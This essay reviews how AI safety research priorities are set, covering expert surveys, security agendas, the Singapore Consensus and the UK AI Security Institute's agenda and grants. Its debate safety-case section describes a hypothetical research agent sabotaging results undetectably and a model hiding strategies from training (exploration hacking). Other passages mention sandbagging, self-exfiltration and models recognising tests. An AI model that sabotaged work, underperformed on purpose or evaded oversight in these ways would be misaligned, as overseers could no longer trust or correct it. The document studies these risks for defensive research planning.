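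Averages can also hide disagreement. Among the areas for which the team published variances, raters disagreed most about designing AI systems so that engineers can verify their safety. Twelve people rated this area, and it ranked 45th. A funder who can tolerate some failures may prefer an area that divides experts this sharply to one that they all consider mediocre, even though the two can have the same average score.

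O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They had hoped for more respondents and ask readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many. They warn that having so many machine-learning academics in the survey may have raised the scores of topics popular in that field, that they could not check whether respondents favoured their own work because responses were anonymous, and that the two-year, $10 million test puts long-term research at a disadvantage. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that were not on the list. New problems, including some posed by "reasoning" models, emerged in the months after the survey closed.

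The team also dropped 29 areas because two or fewer people answered one of the questions. These include all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, along with evaluations of how well AI can automate AI research. Their absence from the ranking does not mean they scored low.

### What the scores leave out

The importance score measures how strongly people agree that a solution would significantly reduce severe harm, not the size of the reduction. An area that might prevent a few hundred deaths and one that might prevent millions could both get a 5, so the ratings are not on the ratio scale that multiplication requires.

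The two statements also describe different amounts of progress. The importance statement assumes that researchers solve the core problems and that someone uses the solutions, while the tractability statement requires only measurable advances. In some areas, $10 million could easily produce better benchmarks and many good papers without bringing a solution much closer, and those areas would still score well on both statements.

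Respondents did not estimate how neglected each area was. The word "additional" in the tractability statement may have led some of them to consider current funding, but the survey has no figures for it. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless describe evaluations of dangerous capabilities as underfunded. Their direct evidence is thin. Of the 31 respondents who favoured such work, five wrote that a lack of money for top talent was the main bottleneck. O'Brien and colleagues also mention that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had already given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks.

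Many of the areas overlap. For example, monitoring AI agents has much in common with controlling untrusted models, and evaluations for deception overlap with work on models that deliberately underperform in tests. One grant could advance both areas in a pair, so funding the second may be worth less once the first is funded. The overlap also weakens the finding that six of the top ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities, because that count depends partly on how finely the team divided the subject.

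The survey informs a funder's decision about where to put $10 million over two years, but it does not connect the research to anyone else's decisions. For example, respondents rated biological evaluations highly without saying which result should stop a company from releasing a model, or whether the company would have that result in time. The team asked what would best indicate progress in each area, which is more than many agendas do, but the comments they summarise cover four areas and include no specific measure.

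Some of the advice to funders is also hard to match to the scores. For the next two years, O'Brien and colleagues recommend evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tests of multi-agent systems and "scalable oversight tools." In their list of categories, scalable oversight means methods such as debate between AI models, and the five areas in that category rank between 32nd and 69th. They may have meant the monitoring of AI agents, which ranked fourth. A funder who followed the listed definition would pay for work that the respondents ranked much lower.

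### A separate ranking for AI security

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, used a more elaborate method on a narrower subject. They studied how to protect AI systems from theft and attack, and how to limit the damage that AI could do to other computer systems. They began by interviewing five of the 30 experts they had invited, and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts then estimated how much effort each of the final 68 projects would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts of reasonable scale.

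The authors ranked the projects by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term accounts for neglectedness, which the 2025 survey did not. If three groups already work on a problem, the formula gives a fourth group a quarter of the credit. This is crude, because the fourth group might add almost nothing or might be the first to do the job well. The count also includes only work the researchers could find. If they found no existing effort but missed a single confidential one, the score would be twice what it should have been.

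These are some of the results:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Hub of AI security guidance and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |

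Very few projects do well on both measures. By Gekker and colleagues' scores, only the auditing protocols rank in both top tens. They write that the framework for AI agents does too, but it came 11th for importance. In the published tables, which merge three related projects on sharing information, the merged item and the framework appear in both. The auditing protocols are missing from the cost-effectiveness table despite having the second-highest score.

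The lists differ so much because the cost-effectiveness ranking mostly reflects how easy and uncrowded the work is. Importance varies by a factor of about five among the 20 projects with published scores, but the number it is divided by, which reflects difficulty and crowding, is about 4 for the hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing.

The importance scores depend heavily on how the ratings were converted. Marks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 became −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. A scale like this is reasonable because some projects probably are many times more important than others. But it makes a 5 worth ten times as much as a 4, so with about a dozen raters, a single person can decide the outcome.

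The published averages and standard deviations are detailed enough to recover some of the original marks. The hub, which came first for cost-effectiveness, was rated by twelve people, who gave it one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The average was 2.75 before conversion. The converted marks add up to 105, of which the 5 contributes 100. If that person had given a 4, the hub's importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33, well outside the top ten.

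The importance list is fragile in the same way. Nine people rated the deterrence strategy, and four gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, it would have dropped from first to seventh. Its ordinary average was 4.0, lower than that of six other projects in the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the scores sensitive to individual judgments.

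The two studies agree on some points. Respondents to the 2025 survey rated confidential computing as important but hard to advance with $10 million, and the security experts ranked it fourth for importance but rated it the least cost-effective of the 20 published projects. Both groups took a similar view of preventing a model from copying itself out of a company's control. Agreement between panels that answered different questions is better evidence than either study's exact scores. However, the panels' organisers were not entirely independent, because Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI, gave feedback on the survey and co-wrote the security agenda.

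#### Commercial interests

The security agenda discloses in detail that several of its authors could profit from its recommendations. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Nevo founded the company and own shares in it. The agenda calls for auditing protocols, security standards and specifications for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), all of which could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the agenda has a whole chapter on such monitoring.

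RAND, which employs some of the other authors, arranged a review by people with no financial interest in the affected organisations. The reviewers read the disclosure first. RAND asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the authors' businesses, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

A review like this can catch a biased formula or an unsupported claim. It is less able to correct for the choice of participants, whom the organisers found largely through their own professional networks, or for ideas that nobody in those networks proposed. The scores don't suggest that the authors simply promoted their own services, since something else ranked first on each list, but a second workshop run by people with no commercial interest in the results would be a better check than reviewing the same results again.

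### Why a ranking of risks is not a ranking of research

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* had a much larger panel, which assessed risks rather than research areas. The 272 experts considered 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. They judged that 18 of the risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations added no new safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something like the collapse of democratic norms. They rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information as the five most severe risks.

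A study's value depends on how much it would reduce a risk, which may have little to do with how large the risk is. Giving the most research money to the worst risk on such a list may therefore not do the most good. In an invented example, one risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and $10 million of research would lower that to 19.9%. Another has a 5% chance, and the same money would lower it to 4%. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, research on the smaller risk does ten times as much good.

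Some severe risks may not need much research. If competition pushes companies to release unsafe models, governments might do more by enforcing rules than by funding more experiments. MIT's experts also considered a scenario in which organisations take practical, cost-effective measures. They still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, neither of which was among the five most severe. Competitive dynamics and false information were no longer above that level. The order of the risks therefore changes once experts consider what people can do about them, even before considering what research would add.

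The risk study can still help correct a research ranking. Its 24 risks include loss of privacy and unfair discrimination, which the 2025 survey could not rank because it received too few answers. The study may have its own biases, because many of its authors also served as experts, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design. MIT states that the bank did not influence the data or analysis.

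### Can experts judge research in advance?

These scores would be of little use if experts could not tell promising research from unpromising research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a small version of this problem in *TASTE*. They used an AI model to write proposals for AI safety experiments, then asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of proposals. They scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared the two pairs' preferences.

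Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. To select clear cases, the final test used 92 comparisons in which the scores also differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement was 77%.

The 2025 survey collected individual ratings with no discussion, so the 53% figure is worrying. It does not apply directly to the survey, because whole fields probably differ more in value than proposals that one model wrote, often in answer to the same question. The researchers also had little time, about ten minutes per proposal by one reader's estimate in the online discussion of *TASTE*. Survey organisers could copy the easier parts of the method by letting respondents discuss their scores and recording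 how confident they are.

Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that their judgments are accurate. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of proposals to see which turned out better, and experts who talk to each other can converge on a mistake. A funder could test its reviewers by funding a few proposals they rejected and, some years later, comparing the results with those of the proposals they approved.

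AI models are not yet a good substitute for these reviewers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and almost all the models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The comparison somewhat favours the reviewers, because they could discuss their answers and the models could not.

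### Whether funders used the rankings

In its online summary of the survey, *Expert Survey*, the think tank IAPS recommended that Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation consider funding the most promising areas directly. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Gekker and colleagues name a grant that anyone made, moved or cancelled because of their rankings, but both wrote before funders could respond. The survey report mentions that Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, including tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. That call for proposals closed in April 2025, a month before the survey came out, so the ranking cannot have prompted it.

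Later grants for evaluations of dangerous capabilities would prove little, because funders already favoured that work. It would be more convincing if a funder published its reasons for moving money into an area it had ignored, or for ending a programme that had scored badly.

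## The Singapore Consensus and its list of research priorities by policy area

The 2025 expert survey ranked research by averaging respondents' scores. In April of that year, Singapore's government tried another method, inviting scientists, AI companies and officials from rival countries to agree on a shared text. The resulting Singapore Consensus has two editions, from May 2025 and July 2026. Neither ranks the research, but the second includes a short note that sorts it by policy area, which relates it more closely to government decisions.

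### How contributors reached a consensus

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) report that a committee of eight academics drafted the first edition of the Singapore Consensus, based on the International AI Safety Report and earlier agendas from bodies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it over several rounds of comments. Contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their employers, such as OpenAI, to anything.

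Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) used much the same process for the second edition, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included employees of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff from government AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The host agency, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), wanted an update because AI had become more capable and misuse had grown. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* also calls for international cooperation to make the best use of limited resources. Those limits are a good reason to rank the work.

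Neither edition describes a vote, a rule for accepting comments or a record of objections, so "consensus" means that the drafters judged the revised text to have broad support. This is reasonable evidence that few contributors strongly opposed any topic, but it doesn't show how many would put a given topic first. Comments also tend to make a list longer, because people ask for the topics they want added, while few gain anything by asking to remove a colleague's topic.

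### From stages of development to policy areas

The 2025 edition sorts research by stage into three areas. Risk assessment covers how likely and severe a harm might be. Development covers how engineers specify, build and check a system, and control covers how they monitor it and intervene once it is in use. The last subsection under control is societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse. The 2026 edition makes societal resilience a fourth area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

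This arrangement is awkward for an official with one problem to solve. Someone responsible for biosecurity would find uplift studies under risk assessment, methods for removing dangerous knowledge under development, and the screening of DNA orders under resilience. The 2026 note therefore groups the same research under seven policy areas:

| Policy area | Main concern | Examples of priorities |
|---|---|---|
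| Cyber misuse | Keeping defence ahead of attack | Harder tests of attack ability; faster repair of software flaws |
| Biological and chemical security | Denying would-be attackers help with weapons | Uplift studies with risk thresholds; screening of DNA orders |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Getting companies to adopt common protections | Shared filters for training data; detection tools |
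| Mental health and consumer protection | Preventing harm to users, especially vulnerable ones | Trials of effects on mental health; ways to stop models from affirming harmful beliefs |
| AI agents in the economy | Making agents reliable and secure enough to use | Defences against hidden instructions; monitoring while an agent runs |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify | Limiting misuse that crosses borders and cannot be reversed | Tests of models deliberately retrained for harm; tools for tracing models |
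| Loss of control and automated AI development | Keeping AI systems, including those that supervise other AI, under human control | Tests that still work when a model recognises them; metrics of AI R&D automation |

The note lists about 35 research directions and highlights five that recur across the areas: agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside testers, safety procedures within organisations, shared incident reporting, and hardware that lets a company prove it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets.

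### Biological and chemical security

Bengio and colleagues pair uplift studies with "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk." They cite tests in which models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping with virology protocols. Such tests measure what a model knows, but an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. An uplift study, such as the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices in a laboratory, comes closer to measuring how much a model would help an attacker.

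An uplift study measures the difference between two groups, and people can disagree about what to do with the result. For example, if 30% of novices with the model complete a task, compared with 20% of those without it, the company could call the increase of ten percentage points small, while a critic could call it alarming. If they had agreed beforehand that any increase above five points required extra safeguards, the company would have to add them.

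There may be little time to agree on such thresholds. Several developers say their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and Bengio and colleagues think a major AI-enabled attack may be possible within months or years. They also expect other developers to release similarly capable open-weight models soon. For those models, researchers have to finish the study before release, because developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

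Two other directions aim to make open-weight models safer. One is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the 2025 survey, found that filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training. The other is "unlearning," which tries to remove the knowledge from a trained model. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best current methods withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. A funder could use these findings to argue for filtering because it works better, or for unlearning because it needs more work. The note recommends both and does not suggest how to divide funding between them.

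### Child safety

The entry on child safety is unusual because it says that new science is not the main need. Bengio and colleagues describe the science as comparatively mature and see the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption, and how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. The harm is already widespread. They cite a Unicef estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported in the past year that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes.

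Developers can already filter abusive images out of training data, detect many AI-generated pictures and attach labels that record where a picture came from. Most closed models from reputable companies refuse requests for abusive images, but some commercial providers lack effective safeguards.

Saying that research is not the main need also sets a priority, because it implies that a funder should spend the next dollar on something else. If a company should already be using a detector, a study that produces a slightly better one won't change what the company should do. The funder might achieve more by paying for a common technical standard, or for inspectors to check whether companies follow it.

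The note does not fully apply this reasoning. It identifies a real need for research on safeguards that survive the retraining of open-weight models, and for better figures on how often the abuse occurs. But it also lists detection tools as a priority and never suggests spending less on inventing them. It does not explain how to get companies to adopt the existing tools, because the contributors excluded policy research from the report. They acknowledge in their conclusion that researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents, and that market incentives had not been enough.

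### The note and the five questions

Bengio and colleagues wrote the note to inform decisions about research funding, standards and international coordination, but it doesn't link any research direction to a specific decision or to the body that will make it. Testing open-weight models before release comes closest, because the developer has to decide whether to release the model. But the note doesn't identify any test result that should stop a release. It leaves thresholds to further research and doesn't specify who should set them.

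The note also contains no dates or budgets. The main report gives some indication of timing, saying that better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. The note presents all of its roughly 35 research directions as the ones experts consider most urgent, and ranks neither the directions nor the policy areas. The executive summary does select three critical priorities: misuse, open-weight models, and AI that resists oversight, but together these draw on all four parts of the report.

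The note never mentions the main report's subsections on interpretability (the study of how models work internally) or quantitative verification (which aims to put numerical limits on the chance of harmful behaviour). The main report gives plausible reasons to postpone both. It describes the practical value of interpretability as unclear and current verification methods as impractical for frontier models. But Bengio and colleagues don't say whether they left these subjects out for those reasons or because they didn't fit a policy area.

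The note includes no measure of progress and assigns nobody responsibility for it. Most sections of the main report begin with a summary of recent developments, which would be a useful starting point. For each of the 2026 directions, the next edition could report what researchers had achieved, who had paid for the work and whether anyone had used it.

### The case for leaving the list unranked

Bengio and colleagues state that the Consensus is "not a policy document," and there is a good political argument for keeping it that way. Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, reports that the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration at a Paris summit two months before the first Singapore meeting. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who helped write both editions, told Davies that Paris had left the false impression that people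 disagree about AI safety. He pointed out that companies could share their safety concerns in Singapore without giving away commercial secrets.

A ranking could have made this agreement harder to reach. Companies that release open-weight models might have objected to those models being listed as the top danger, and companies that keep their models closed might have resisted a high ranking for outside scrutiny of how they use AI internally. An unranked list also makes it easier for Chinese and American researchers to publish under the same heading, which has some value even if no funder reads the list.

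This argument justifies leaving the seven areas unranked, but it doesn't explain the other gaps. Contributors could have named a likely user for each direction without ranking anything. They could also have voted anonymously and published the spread of votes, which would have shown where they disagreed without requiring anyone to compromise.

The organisers also present the document as more than a list of agreed topics. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the web page for the 2025 conference, calls for research areas that are "prioritised" and that experts broadly agree are valuable. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials write that the 2025 edition is "not merely a list of ideas" and describe it as a research roadmap. Neither edition qualifies as a road map by the standard of the National Research Council's committee, which expected one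 for nanotechnology research to specify who would do what, and by when.

### Sorting problems by why they remain unsolved

A different kind of list appears in Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They go through the five stages of conventional risk management: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. For each open problem they name the groups best placed to work on it and classify it as one of three kinds:

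- **Lack of consensus:** scientists or engineers do not agree on the answer.
- **Poor fit with established risk management:** methods from other industries don't suit frontier AI, or AI companies' practices conflict with them.
- **Poor implementation:** people broadly agree on what to do but are not doing it properly.

The risk thresholds in the Singapore note show why this is useful. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. That standard combines how bad the outcome is with how likely it is. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which often neglect outside factors such as how many people might try to misuse a model. Ziosi and colleagues divide the subject into several problems, including these:

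| Problem | Kind | Who should work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining acceptable risk in terms of actual harm | Poor fit | Developers, standards bodies, researchers, affected members of the public |
| Modelling risks fully when there is little historical data | Lack of consensus | Developers, risk-modelling researchers, specialists in fields such as biosecurity |
| Getting companies to apply their criteria consistently | Poor implementation | Developers, standards bodies, regulators, outside evaluators |

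More research would help with the modelling problem. It would help less with consistency, because companies already have thresholds but use them differently. Meta treats a threshold mainly as a reason to halt a release or stop development, whereas Anthropic uses thresholds to trigger specific safeguards. In US aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone. An official who read only the phrase "practical thresholds" in the Singapore note might fund a study when a common rule was needed.

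In effect, Bengio and colleagues label child safety a problem of poor implementation, while Ziosi and colleagues classify every problem on their list. That classification gives a funder a reason to leave some problems to regulators or standards bodies, but it doesn't help the funder choose among the rest. Ziosi and colleagues do not rank the problems, and they leave the solutions to people closer to each one. They also warn against judging an area's importance by its number of problems, because an area with few may be poorly understood.

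Naming the groups responsible improves on the Singapore note, but many entries name four or more groups, so each can wait for another to act. The two documents are also not independent, since Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus and a co-author of *Open Problems*, and several others contributed to both.

### Whether anyone has acted on either list

No funding or standards decision is known to cite either document. The closest is a remark by Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, who told the May 2026 meeting that there had been "offers of funding" for research projects prioritised through the Consensus (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She did not name a funder, a sum or a project.

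In the same speech, Teo announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers. The programme is consistent with the 2025 edition's call for research to support outside audits, but Teo did not present it as a response. Singapore also plans to spend S$1 billion on public AI research between 2025 and 2030. The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* lists "responsible AI" as one of four priority areas, a label broad enough to cover much of the Consensus.

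Singapore's leaders have since promoted two of the note's recurring directions. In September 2026 another minister, Tan Kiat How, urged countries to agree on when extra safeguards should apply and how to report incidents (*Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, The Straits Times, 2026). A month later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international trial of incident reporting (*PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Consensus may have encouraged these proposals, but aviation and cybersecurity had systems for sharing incident reports long before 2025, so Singapore's leaders could easily have taken the idea from those fields.

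## The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda and grants

The Singapore contributors did not say who would carry out their research directions or use the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is better placed to say this about its own agenda because it has its own researchers and belongs to a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It also leads a grant fund for outside researchers. AISI's alignment team looks for missing steps in an argument that an AI system is safe, while the fund invites ideas from almost any discipline.

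### How AISI chooses its research areas

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, divides the institute's work into risks and solutions. The research on risks covers six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (which can serve both medicine and weapons), other criminal misuse, AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight, the effects of AI as it spreads through society, and manipulation of people. Two more teams work on measurement. One checks the quality of evaluations, and the other tries to get the best performance out of a model so that tests don't underestimate its abilities.

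The research on solutions has three parts. Safeguards make a model harder to misuse. Control limits the damage from an AI system that may be working against its developer. Alignment aims to produce systems that don't try to cause harm.

AISI focuses on "the most critical risks which governments have a role in addressing." It looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that advanced AI particularly worsens, and that a government-backed research body is well suited to reduce. The last condition makes sense because AISI can work with intelligence and police experts who would not share what they know with a university. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, also listed avoiding duplication of work done elsewhere as a criterion. The 2025 agenda does not list it, though AISI may still consider it.

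The rule leaves out cost and tractability. AISI doesn't rank the six areas or say how it divides its staff and money among them, so a reader can't tell what it would cut if its budget shrank. It also doesn't name the areas it rejected, although privacy and discrimination are not among the six. AISI withholds its work on dual-use science and some of its other methods and objectives because they are sensitive. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from checking how AISI sets priorities for some of the most dangerous risks.

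AISI expects its findings to affect decisions by informing officials in Britain and allied countries, contributing to international standards, and helping companies fix problems in their models. This describes who would use the findings more than which decisions they would affect. In the 2024 post, AISI set a more specific long-term goal of deciding in advance which test results would put a model above each capability threshold, but the agenda contains no such thresholds.

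AISI has thought more carefully about timing. Its staff design the tests and draft the reports before they receive a model. In the system AISI described in 2024, automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including the report. Worrying results lead to another week or two of manual testing and then, if necessary, to several weeks of work by outside experts or an uplift study. This is efficient because AISI runs the slow tests only when the quick ones suggest they might matter. However, a quick test that misses a danger would end the process too early, and AISI lists the reliability of its quick tests as an open question.

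AISI called the agenda a snapshot of its priorities. By late October 2026, AISI's *Blog* listed no replacement. The closest post, from 12 October, covered the technical practices that frontier AI companies most urgently need.

### How a safety case produces research questions

AISI says it uses safety cases to decide which experiments to run. The writer of a safety case starts with a claim that a decision-maker would have to accept, such as "this AI agent will not cause unacceptable harm if we use it in this way." The writer then breaks it into smaller claims until each can be supported by a proof, an experiment or other evidence, and notes anything that could undermine that evidence. Any claim without good evidence becomes a research question.

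*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a hypothetical company that wants an AI agent to do some of its AI research. The agent is somewhat better than people at the work and runs in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results in ways that human readers can't detect.

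The company's proposed defence is to train the agent through debate. Two AI models argue over an answer, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards the models accordingly. In the version that Buhl and colleagues use, one model divides its conclusion into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The hope is that honesty will be the best strategy for both. The safety case then depends on four claims:

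| Claim | Proposed evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to debate well | A proof that good debaters can exist with realistic computing power; signs that more training brings little improvement | A way to show that the models did not avoid useful strategies on purpose |
| Models that debate well give correct answers in almost all cases | A proof that a short debate gives nearly the same answer as checking every argument; trials of human judges | Evidence that small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer; ways to correct judges' biases |
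| The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent | Continued training, with a debate about every action | Checks that the updates are frequent enough and reach every copy |
| The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm | Expert estimates of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Protection against subtle sabotage spread over many runs |

The gap in the first row concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then appear complete even though the model could do better. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and do not know how to close it. One of their suggestions is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, it probably was not holding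 back. Another is to create models that deliberately hold back and test whether researchers can catch them. A researcher could begin either study without solving the rest of the problem.

The second claim has a different problem. Checking every possible argument and counterargument would take far too long, so a debate follows only one path, much as a single game of Go reveals something about which player is stronger. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a realistic amount of time. Buhl and colleagues think their version of debate avoids this problem, but only if small errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer. They had no evidence for this condition and left its box in the diagram blank.

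Researchers can derive a numerical target from the fourth claim. In an invented example, the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and needs at least 10 bad ones to sabotage a paper. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would make about 5 errors, too few even if it chose each one to do as much damage as possible. At 2%, it would make about 20. Training would therefore have to keep the error rate well below 1%. If the agent could continue its sabotage in the next run, two runs at 0.5% might be enough, which is why the company resets the data centre each time. Buhl and colleagues do not estimate any of these numbers.

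Their sketch formed the basis of the alignment section of AISI's agenda. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a post published the day after the agenda, describes the next step as restating the gaps as problems that specialists in other fields can solve. For example, complexity theorists could study how to make a debate less sensitive to small errors, and cognitive scientists could study the judges' mistakes. The team believed that researchers could work on most of the problems in parallel and that there was enough work for ten times as many theorists.

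#### Which gap to fill first

The sketch's structure suggests a way to rank its gaps, although the sketch doesn't rank them itself. Suppose a company is 90% confident in three of the claims and 20% confident in the fourth. If the claims are independent, its confidence that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 15%. A study that raised confidence in the weakest claim to 40% would double this to 29%, while a study that made the company certain of one of the other claims would raise it only to 16%. The weakest claim is therefore the best target unless it is much harder to study. Neither result alone would persuade a cautious company to use the agent.

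The method also depends on choosing a promising argument at the start. If debate doesn't work, theorems about a particular form of debate will lose much of their value, although research on exploration hacking would still help with other training methods. Even a complete case would cover only situations where a few errors do little damage. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and acknowledge that an agent could mislead people with statements that are technically true.

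*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader objection that alignment researchers tend to write a safety case to justify a system that developers have already built, while engineers in older safety-critical industries use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A safety case written after the system is built would raise few questions about how to design it differently. The debate sketch largely avoids this problem because it specifies the training method and the data centre before anyone has built the agent.

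### The Alignment Project

AISI uses a much looser approach for the Alignment Project, the international grant fund it launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. *Our priority research areas* covers research on how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It groups this research by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Some fields get much more detail than others, but AISI says this "should not be read as a signal" of their importance and mostly reflects where its staff and collaborators have worked. Applicants can also propose unlisted research.

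By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications.

In February, DSIT promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the second round would open in the summer. AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI gives no reason there. The fund may have run out of money, since DSIT had described the £27 million as the total available and AISI now says it awarded more than that in the first round.

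#### How AISI chose the projects

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage: relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and whether the team could deliver. To show usefulness in practice, applicants should explain how their findings would reach the people who need them and consider the needs of industry and regulators. This comes close to asking how the research would inform decisions, but applicants don't have to name a decision.

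Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an assigned expert, called a research sponsor. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the final versions. Each funder could also score proposals by its own criteria. The funders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in the results. AISI has not explained how much the funders' scores counted. Its announcement describes three of the winning projects but does not include scores or reasons for rejections.

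AISI pays grants monthly after the work is done and requires reports on agreed milestones. These terms make researchers answerable for their outputs, but not for any effect on how people build or use AI.

#### Why a broad list can attract better proposals

A funder that wants to bring new people into a field has a good reason not to rank its topics. An economist who has never worked on AI safety may not recognise a gap in a debate protocol as a problem about incentives, and AISI's staff may not know which economic theories would help. A list organised by discipline lets the economist start from familiar methods and propose a connection that AISI has not considered. A strict ranking might discourage the economist from applying, or encourage them to present existing work as a solution to the top-ranked problem.

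Two of the winning projects, for example, would not be obvious responses to the gaps in the debate sketch. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour, including what it should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training algorithm designed to make it easier to predict what kind of model will result.

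The drawback is that reviewers have to make the choices left out of the list. They might fund 60 good projects and still leave the most important gap unfilled, and the announcement doesn't match the projects to gaps in any safety case. AISI could match them after making the awards, without narrowing the original call, and then use some of its later grants to fill the remaining gaps. It has used a somewhat narrower approach before. According to AISI's *Grants*, the separate Challenge Fund concentrates on four security problems and asks for research that would not otherwise happen, which is not one of the Alignment Project's five criteria.

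### How AISI's findings reach decisions

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements. It is not a regulator and cannot order a company to change or withhold a model. Its tests can inform a release decision only if the company grants access in time.

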